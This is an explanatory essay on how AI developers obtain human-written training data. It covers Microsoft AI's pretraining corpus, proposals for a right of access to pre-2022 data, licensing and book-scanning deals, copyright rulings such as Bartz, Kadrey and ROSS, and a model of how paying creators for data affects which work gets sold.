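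Few organisations could match the scale of this collection. Microsoft's own crawler, which the company says obeys robots.txt, fetched about 1.2 trillion pages. Filters for policy violations, adult material and blocklisted sites left 794 billion. Removing exact duplicates left 423 billion, and removing near-duplicates left 190 billion, of which 73 billion were in English. After quality filtering, the general English part of this crawl contained about 4.6 billion documents. Microsoft AI added pages from Common Crawl, PDFs, public code from GitHub, and books and journals acquired from publishers and other providers.

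To keep out generated pages, Microsoft AI scored pages with its own detector, inspected the results by hand and removed entire domains that had a lot of machine-generated text. Filtering by domain makes sense because detectors are unreliable on single pages, but it misses generated pages on mostly human sites and removes human pages on mostly generated ones. Visokay and colleagues' trend implies that about one web page in six contained machine-generated text in September 2025, when this collection ended. Microsoft AI doesn't say how much of that text its filter caught.

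Language models helped choose the text by scoring pages for quality and selecting which sections of scientific pages to keep, but they couldn't add any words. Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary* says that the company later used synthetic data in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Only the training before those stages was therefore free of deliberately added machine-generated text.

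The collection continues past 2022, with code running to June 2025, web pages to September 2025, PDFs to December 2025, and books and journals to March 2026. The *MAI Thinking 1 Model Card* gives a single date of July 2025, which doesn't match these dates. The next table shows what went into pretraining.

| Source | Distinct tokens available (trillions) | Tokens trained on (trillions) | Average passes |
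|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 | 16.4 | 2.2 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Other PDFs | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| General web text | 8.1 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Other multilingual text | 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

Microsoft AI ran short of good mathematical text and had to repeat it more than five times, but it left nearly half of its general web text and almost all of its other multilingual text unused. The supply of ordinary human prose therefore didn't limit this developer at 30 trillion tokens. More than half of the training text was code, which looks like the part least certain to be human-written. Many programmers were already using AI assistants by June 2025. Microsoft AI reports removing files that ordinary software tools generate automatically, but its account of the GitHub data doesn't mention checking for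 code written by a language model.

The model did well after reinforcement learning, scoring 97.0% on AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition), 87.7% on LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems), and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro (fixing real software). Microsoft AI considers it competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range Anthropic model that is well short of the strongest models of late 2026.

Scores after reinforcement learning also reflect that training, so comparing base models, which haven't been through it, is more informative about the human text. Microsoft AI measured how well several base models predicted text they hadn't seen, in bits per byte, where lower is better.

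| Test text | MAI base model | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.244 | 0.248 | 0.240 |
| Questions and answers | 0.442 | 0.446 | 0.434 |
| Science and engineering | 0.398 | 0.404 | 0.394 |
| Mathematics | 0.384 | 0.385 | 0.379 |

Microsoft's model beat Kimi K2, which is about the same size, on all four tests and lost to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which uses 1.4 times as many parameters for each token. This is good evidence that a developer can build a strong base model in 2026 without generating any of the training text. It isn't evidence that human text is better than a mixture of human and synthetic text, because the models differ in design and size as well as data, and Microsoft AI chose the tests and doesn't report training the same model with synthetic text or with the rejected domains left in. None of the tests covers small languages or obscure places.

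In one of its earlier experiments, Microsoft AI trained two models, each using 23 billion parameters per token, on about 20 trillion tokens. One data mixture had extra science, much of it from two high-quality sources that contained many near-duplicates. The other had more code and hardly any text from those two sources. The science-heavy mixture did better on scientific text in small trials and early in the full run, but the other overtook it about halfway through. Microsoft AI suspects that a lack of variety held the first model back. If so, small trials could overstate how useful a small, clean archive would be for training a large model.

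### A legal right to human data

Microsoft can crawl a trillion pages and buy books for training data, but a start-up can't. In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues argue that the law should address this disadvantage. Companies that collected text before late 2022 have a supply uncontaminated by AI output, which newcomers can no longer gather. The paper compares this text to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which manufacturers of sensitive instruments prize for its low radioactivity. The established companies also have millions of users who rate their models' answers. A newcomer needs such users to build a good model, but can't attract them until it has one.

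European competition law currently offers little help to rivals seeking data. To force a company to share its data, a rival would have to show that the company is dominant, that its refusal shuts others out of a market and that it has no good justification. The company can answer that copyright, trade secrets or privacy prevent it from sharing. Such cases take years, which is too long for a start-up living on investors' money. In 2021 Germany introduced a rule designed for claims to data, but it hasn't yet proved effective.

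Burden and colleagues therefore suggest requiring holders of large clean datasets to give access to anyone who can show a need for it, in return for compensation based on reasonable costs. A trusted body, perhaps an international organisation, could hold the data and charge a fee each time someone trained on it. Commercial users would pay more, and non-commercial researchers might pay nothing. Some of the money could go to the main contributors. For sensitive data, developers could use federated learning, which trains the model where the data is stored, so the data never leaves. Companies with very popular AI services might also have to let competitors offer models on those services, so that newcomers could collect human feedback.

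The argument from model collapse is the weakest part of the case. Collapse is much less of a threat when developers keep their old human data and filter new data, and anyone can already download Common Crawl's snapshots from before 2022. Microsoft also built a good model, MAI-Thinking-1, from a collection that runs well past that date, although as an established company it had resources that a newcomer lacks.

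The argument from competition is stronger. Newcomers lack private data, namely licensed books, old messages and documents on large platforms, and user ratings. But a right of access to this data would also do the most damage. People didn't write those messages for the platform to train on, let alone for its competitors, and federated learning doesn't answer that objection, because a model can memorise what it trains on. People who knew that any qualified developer could demand access might well write less or move elsewhere, as some photographers seem to have done when Unsplash released their pictures.

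A narrower version would keep most of the benefit. The trusted body could hold dated copies of public pages, out-of-copyright books and whatever else owners agreed to deposit, with published rules on who may train on them. A separate scheme could give access to ratings from users who consent. Neither would require a court ruling that anyone had abused a dominant position. The public archive would be worth having even if model collapse never became a problem, because historians and journalists need it too.

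### What a frozen archive can't supply

An archive that stops in late 2022 goes out of date, however well it is protected. The share still relevant after t years is e^(−dt), where d is the yearly rate of loss. After four years, 96% is still relevant at a 1% rate, 67% at 10%, and 14% at 50%.

Such an archive lacks some material that has no older equivalent, including records of how people talk to chatbots, what irritates them about machine prose and how schools have changed their exams in response. It also lacks later corrections, so a scientific paper that its authors withdrew in 2024 still looks sound. Its evidence of what people value also ends at the archive's cutoff date.

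Variety is a partial exception, because old material can still be new to the archive. A library that digitises Breton newspapers from 1930 or transcribes recordings from the 1970s adds work that must be human, because it predates chatbots. Training on this material would make a model's Breton much better, but also rather old-fashioned, without the words young speakers have coined since.

Keeping a model current requires a continuing supply of identifiable human work, but that supply needn't be enormous. Öncel and colleagues got their modest improvements from 6 billion carefully filtered tokens, about 4.5 billion words, or 9 million articles of 500 words. Newspapers, universities, courts and parliaments could probably supply that much together and identify who wrote it. Court judgments and parliamentary debates are often public already. For news, a developer would need publishers' agreement,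 and nearly two thirds of newspapers in Zyte's sample disallow at least one AI crawler.

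## Paying people to keep supplying new material

Newspapers, universities and parliaments could write enough each year to keep a model up to date, but somebody has to pay the writers. AI companies already spend a lot on human material, and much of that money goes to the owners of existing work. Such payments may well be fair, but they add to the supply only if makers earn more by making something new, and if that extra income, plus whatever else the new work earns, covers the cost of making it.

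### Licences, contributor funds and crawl charges

The best-known deals are with companies that own a large archive and keep adding to it. Reddit told investors in February 2024 that it had signed data licences worth $203 million over two to three years. In May 2024 News Corp agreed to license its journalism to OpenAI, and the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, valued the deal at more than $250 million over five years.

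Both deals give the owner a reason to keep new material coming, since an archive that stops growing will be worth less when the licence comes up for renewal. News Corp employs journalists, so some of its licence fees can pay for reporting, although nothing obliges the company to hire anyone. Reddit's fees go to the company rather than to the users who write the posts.

Book licences mostly pay for old work. In November 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its nonfiction authors a three-year licence for books already in print, at $5,000 a title, with half going to the author. *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are snapping up old books", July 2026), published by the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost (钛媒体), quotes Oli Huggins of the publisher Packt, who says AI companies offer about $10 a book for a permanent licence. The gap between these offers suggests that the market hasn't settled on a price.

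An author who expects every future book to earn $2,500 from AI licensing has a slightly stronger reason to write one. But that amount will seldom decide whether the author writes a book, and $10 never will, because a book can take a year or more.

Apple is negotiating with publishers to pay them when Siri, its voice assistant, uses their content, according to *AI语料短缺瓶颈凸显 数据基建新机遇有望释放* (August 2026), a report in the Chinese financial newspaper Securities Times (证券时报). This is closer to paying for new work than earlier agreements, which paid for access and training rights. A publisher with today's news would earn more than one with only an archive. The arrangement would also favour subjects that many people ask about, so it would do more to keep material current than to make it varied.

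Contributor funds pay individuals whose work is used to train AI. The stock-photo company Shutterstock earned $104 million in 2023 from licensing its collection to AI developers, and it shares part of such revenue with the people who made the images. According to *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, Shutterstock divides the money by the number of images each person contributed. If a fund has $1 million to share among 100,000 images, each image earns $10, and a photographer who uploads one more gets roughly another $10.

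This brings in new material, but not necessarily the right kind. A photograph that took a day earns the same as a snapshot. An image generator can make a picture for a cent or so, and unless the platform can detect such pictures, the fund will pay people to submit them. Deezer's experience with generated tracks and fake streams suggests that people would try to collect money this way.

In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing a system that lets websites charge AI crawlers for each request and block those that don't pay. At one cent a page, a site needs a million paid requests to earn $10,000. A developer who keeps a copy pays for an old page only once, so most of the later income would come from new or changed pages. This gives sites an incentive to keep publishing, but developers can't judge a page before paying for it, and sites can also charge for generated text.

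### Buying and scanning printed books

A developer can also buy a book and scan it, which avoids negotiating with the author. 钛媒体 reports on an investigation by the news site 404 Media into bulk purchases of second-hand books through ISBNdb, whose catalogue has more than 111 million titles. Orders range from 1,000 to a million books. The buyers hardly care about subject or price. Books printed before 2022 attract them because nobody could have written those with ChatGPT. One bookseller used to sell about 20 books a week and now sells hundreds.

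Court files show that Anthropic started Project Panama in early 2024 and within a year had spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of printed books. Workers cut off the spines, fed the loose pages through fast scanners and sent the remains for recycling.

Money spent on second-hand books goes to dealers, and the writers get nothing from the resale. Buying these books can't produce new writing either, because they are finished and many of their authors are dead. It can add variety to the training data. Many of the books are local histories, memoirs that their authors paid to print, and works in small languages, the kinds of text that web crawls lack. But the scans go into a private collection, and nobody outside the company checks whether a destroyed copy was one of the last. Adding a book to one company's training set can therefore make it unavailable to everyone else.

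### Hired experts and users' conversations

Payments to experts come closest to paying for new work directly, because experts earn money only if they write something. Developers hire doctors, lawyers, programmers and others to write difficult problems, model answers and instructions for grading. Mercor, a company that recruits these experts, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour. At that rate, it would pay about $550 million a year.

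Paying people to write is an expensive way to get text. At $85 an hour and 500 words an hour, a billion dollars buys about 8 billion tokens. That is slightly more than Öncel and colleagues used to update their small models, but less than a thousandth of a 10-trillion-token training set. Developers therefore hire people for expertise and judgement and get bulk text elsewhere. Developers also choose the subjects, and a company that sells coding assistants has little reason to commission short stories in Breton. The results stay private, so they add to human production but not to the public supply of material.

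Usage logs cost the developer nothing extra. OpenAI said in July 2025 that people sent ChatGPT 2.5 billion prompts a day. If people type an average of 30 tokens per prompt, that comes to about 27 trillion tokens a year, three quarters the size of the largest disclosed training set. The supply of useful text must be much smaller, because people repeat themselves, paste in other people's writing and can often opt out of training. Still, these logs may be the largest new source of human writing that any developer has.

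Chatbot users get the service as their reward whether or not they write anything another person would want to read. Their logs are therefore good evidence of what people want and how they phrase it, and users will keep producing them as long as people use chatbots. But the logs contain few finished essays and little reporting. If a reporter stops attending council meetings, people's questions about the meetings won't reveal what happened there.

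### How the law sets the price

How much a developer will pay for a licence depends on what it can lawfully do without one. Suppose training on a certain book is worth $50 to a developer. If the law lets the developer buy a used copy for $10 and scan it for $5, it has little reason to pay more than $15 for a licence. If training requires the copyright owner's permission, the owner can charge up to $50. A developer that has already copied the book illegally also has to consider damages, which American courts can set as high as $150,000 for each work.

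American judges have disagreed about which of these situations applies. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup found that fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, covered both training on books and scanning books that Anthropic had bought. He found that it did not cover keeping millions of pirated books in a central library.

Anthropic settled the piracy claim for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of the more than 482,000 books covered. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that a judge gave final approval in July 2026, and that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that it is the largest known settlement of an American copyright case, and that the judge rejected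 objections that it was too small.

The $3,000 is a poor guide to the price of training data. Anthropic paid it because of how it had obtained the books, and it could have bought most of them second-hand for a tiny fraction of that. The settlement gives developers a reason to buy their copies, which helps booksellers more than authors. It also pays for books written years ago, and the amount doesn't depend on what their authors do next.

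The reasoning in *Kadrey v. Meta*, from the same month, instead favors copyright holders, even though Meta won. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled against thirteen authors because they had offered too little evidence of harm, but he thought that training without permission would be unlawful in many cases. His reason was that a model trained on books can flood the market with competing ones, a harm known as market dilution. As EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes, both decisions depended on the facts of the case, so neither settles the question for other developers.

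Market dilution matters more for the future supply than piracy does, because generated books could take away the sales that pay for new human ones. Dilution is hard to prove because a novelist has to show which sales were lost to machine-written novels rather than to novels by other people.

Both judges refused to count lost training fees as harm. Doing so would be circular, since authors can lose a fee only if the law already entitles them to one. The district judge in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* had taken the opposite view in February 2025. ROSS had trained a rival search tool on summaries of court opinions from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), a commentary on the ruling, says the judge gave substantial weight to harm to the market for legal AI training data. The law firm Skadden adds, in *Court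 Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), that ROSS had not shown that there was no potential market for such licences. On this view, each new licensing deal makes unlicensed training harder to defend.

ROSS appealed and lost in September 2026, in the first decision by an American appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use. The court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), describes how contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, many with questions taken from the Westlaw summaries. The court found that ROSS had copied for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and aimed to compete with it directly. ROSS could have written its questions from about ten million court opinions that nobody owns. The court rejected the argument that the summaries were quicker to use: “Unlike necessity, ease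 is not a justification for copying” (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*).

The decision shows how copyright can support new work without a licence for training. Westlaw's editors write summaries of new opinions because lawyers pay to read them, and the ruling protects that income from a substitute. But ROSS's tool retrieved passages from existing opinions and generated no text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect parties in the pending AI cases to test the court's reasoning almost immediately.

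The most important of those cases is probably the one the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the federal government has told the judge that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad liability. The news organisations reply that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

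Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that by early November 2026 the publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works and awaiting a ruling. Several of the 20 outside briefs supporting OpenAI argue against the market-dilution argument. Even if OpenAI wins outright, developers would still need to license access to news articles behind paywalls. But publishers would have little else to sell, and those whose pages are open to everyone would have almost nothing.

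European law differs in letting copyright owners opt out of commercial text and data mining. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright in nine German songs because its models had memorised the lyrics. That same month, the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. Copyright owners can therefore collect little in a country that requires payment if developers train their models elsewhere.

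In March 2026 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution on copyright and generative AI that called for paying creators and letting them opt out. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* also mentions a statutory licence as an option under consideration in the EU. Under such a licence, developers could train on any covered work at a rate set by law. This would avoid millions of negotiations but would prevent owners from refusing or negotiating a higher price.

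### When a platform has to pay for training data

Requiring payment can change what a platform sells, and creators can end up better paid but with fewer customers. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* shows this with a model of a platform that sells two creators' work alongside an AI trained on both. One creator's work is better than the other's. Buyers have different tastes, and they get less from work whose style is far from their taste. The AI's output is only about as good as the average of the two creators' work, but it can match each buyer's taste exactly.

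The platform sets one price for human work and another for the AI's. It pays each creator a fixed share of the revenue from their sales. Creators bear a cost to stay on the platform, and if they leave, they take their training data with them.

When the platform doesn't pay for data, both creators earn money only from sales. The platform would like to move more buyers to the AI because it keeps all of the AI's revenue. But if it moves too many, the weaker creator can't cover the cost of staying and leaves, which makes the AI worse. The platform therefore keeps human work cheap enough for the weaker creator to sell enough to break even.

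When the platform has to share the AI revenue, the weaker creator can earn enough from that share alone. The platform no longer needs to protect creators' sales to keep getting their data, so it raises the price of human work until no one buys from the weaker creator. Both creators still supply their data, so the AI is as good as before, and its price is unchanged.

The table shows this calculation for 1,000 buyers, using the settings from the paper's illustration and counting one unit of value as $100. Creators get 30% of the revenue that the platform shares.

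| | Before AI | AI, data unpaid | AI, data paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers of the weaker creator's work | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Buyers of the stronger creator's work | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| Buyers of AI work | 0 | 602 | 925 |
| Price of human work | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of AI work | – | $55 | $55 |
| Weaker creator's income after costs | $500 | $0 | $7,100 |
| Stronger creator's income after costs | $2,600 | $2,800 | $8,100 |
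| Platform's profit | $10,600 | $42,900 | $38,900 |
| Buyers' gain over what they pay | $9,800 | $6,200 | $300 |

Compared with unpaid training, payment makes creators much better off and buyers much worse off. The total gain rises by about 5%, from $51,900 to $54,400, because more buyers get something that fits their taste. The platform loses $4,000 in this example, so it would pay only if the law required it. If creators' costs were high enough, it would pay voluntarily, because keeping them through sales would cost more than sharing the AI revenue.

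The difference grows as the AI improves. Without payment, the platform raises the AI's price, but the creators' sales don't change. With payment, the stronger creator also loses buyers, and in this example an improvement worth $15 a purchase is enough to give the AI the whole market.

The result is fairly robust within the model, but if getting good output from the AI takes effort worth more than about $36 a purchase, the weaker creator starts selling again. The model also has only one platform, where both creators have to charge the same price. A creator who could sell elsewhere for $35 would be very unlikely to accept a price of $62.50 and no customers. Total displacement therefore looks overstated for writers and musicians who can reach their audience in several ways, and more realistic for stock photographers who depend on one or two marketplaces.

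### Whether a creator without an audience keeps working

The weaker creator in the model stays on the platform but doesn't necessarily make anything new. The model treats the quality of each creator's work as fixed, and the paper leaves open whether payments would sustain new production. The paper also assumes that creators who leave can withdraw their data. If the platform has a permanent licence, or an AI model that it never needs to retrain, it can let a creator go and still benefit from their old work.

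Extending the example shows why the incentive is weak. Suppose the weaker creator could spend $500 on new work that would make each AI purchase worth $1 more. With 925 purchases, the platform could earn another $925, so the work is worth making. But the creators' 30% share is about $278, and the weaker creator gets half of that, or $139, which doesn't cover the $500 cost. If 1,000 creators shared equally, the one who paid for the new work would get 28 cents.

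Equal sharing thus helps keep people on the platform but gives them little incentive to work. In a version of the model where the weaker creator's data barely improves the AI, equal shares still keep that creator on the platform. If the platform pays in proportion to each contribution, the same creator may not earn enough to stay.

People work without an audience when somebody pays them for each piece. The experts who write training problems do this, as do people who write manuals or take product photographs. It is much less safe to assume that payment can replace an audience for work that people make partly to be seen. Stack Overflow's experts lost readers and questioners and then left, and the Unsplash photographers uploaded less after their pictures went into a training set. Neither case tests the assumption directly, because neither group received a share of AI revenue. A platform could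 test it by paying a random half of its creators for training data and comparing the quantity and quality of what each half uploads over the next two years.

An audience also affects what people make. A comedian who writes only for a training set learns what the grader likes, rather than which jokes work when told to an audience. Even if the payments kept up the quantity of new work, that work could become weaker evidence of what people value.

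### Which payments support one more original work

The proposed schemes are easier to compare using a single example. Suppose an original piece would take $1,000 worth of a writer's time and bring in $600 from readers. The piece is worth making to the writer only if a scheme pays at least $400 for making it. The amounts in the table are illustrative.

| Scheme | How it pays | Extra income from the new piece |
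|---|---|---|
| Fee for existing works | $3,000 for an earlier book | $0 |
| Commission | $400 on delivery | $400 |
| Revenue share by volume | $1 million among 100,000 pieces | $10 |
| Revenue share by influence | 30% of the $2,000 that the piece adds to AI revenue | $600 |
| Collective licence at a flat rate | $10 million among 100,000 pieces | $100 |
| Levy, shared equally | $1 million among 10,000 registered writers | $0 |
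| Public grant | $400 towards the piece | $400 |

Paying suppliers according to their data's influence on the model looks best, because it rewards what each piece adds, but that influence is hard to measure. One method, Data Shapley, averages how much a model improves when a supplier's data is added to every possible combination of the other suppliers' data. Twenty suppliers can be combined in more than a million ways, and the calculation can require retraining the model for many of them. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* describes the method as practical only for a few large suppliers. Some approximations need less computation, but researchers dispute whether they measure importance accurately in large models.

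That paper's proposal requires neither this calculation nor AI detection. The platform tops up the earnings of some creators, and in the model this leads people to make more high-value work by hand. The proposal depends on the platform losing money when generated work crowds out what its users want, and an AI developer that trains on a web crawl has no such users.

Collective licensing mainly solves the problem of bargaining. A writer alone can't negotiate with OpenAI, but an organisation acting for all writers can get a better price. Dai and colleagues propose a data intermediary of this kind. How the organisation divides the money matters just as much. A flat rate pays the same for the thousandth article on a subject as for the first, and even with ten times the revenue it still leaves the writer $300 short.

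A levy is the easiest of these to collect. Many European countries already charge one on blank media and devices to compensate for private copying, and a government could charge AI companies a percentage of their revenue without proving what they trained on. If the proceeds are shared equally, or in proportion to past sales, they are income support for established creators. That may be justified when creators have lost customers to AI, but a writer would receive the same amount without writing anything new. The levy would do more to maintain the supply of new material if it paid for commissions or grants.

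Commissions work well when the buyer can describe what it wants, such as 500 problems in tax law or 100 hours of recorded Breton conversation. But an AI developer is unlikely to commission material whose value nobody can foresee, such as the first post about a bug it doesn't know exists. Developers also have no reason to share what they commission, or to pay for work on subjects that few of their customers ask about.

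Public funding can cover those gaps. A grant can support local reporting or a small language because they matter to the people who use them. It can also require the recipient to publish openly, which private commissions and licensing deals usually don't. Every developer could then train on the result, including those that can't afford an archive.

The main weakness of government grants is that some recipients would have done the work anyway. If 100 writers get $400 each and 60 of them would have written their pieces regardless, the 40 additional pieces cost $1,000 each. The committees that award grants also have their own tastes, and government funding is awkward for journalists who report on the government. Taxpayers would also be paying for material that some very rich companies use, which is the best argument for funding the grants with a levy on those companies.
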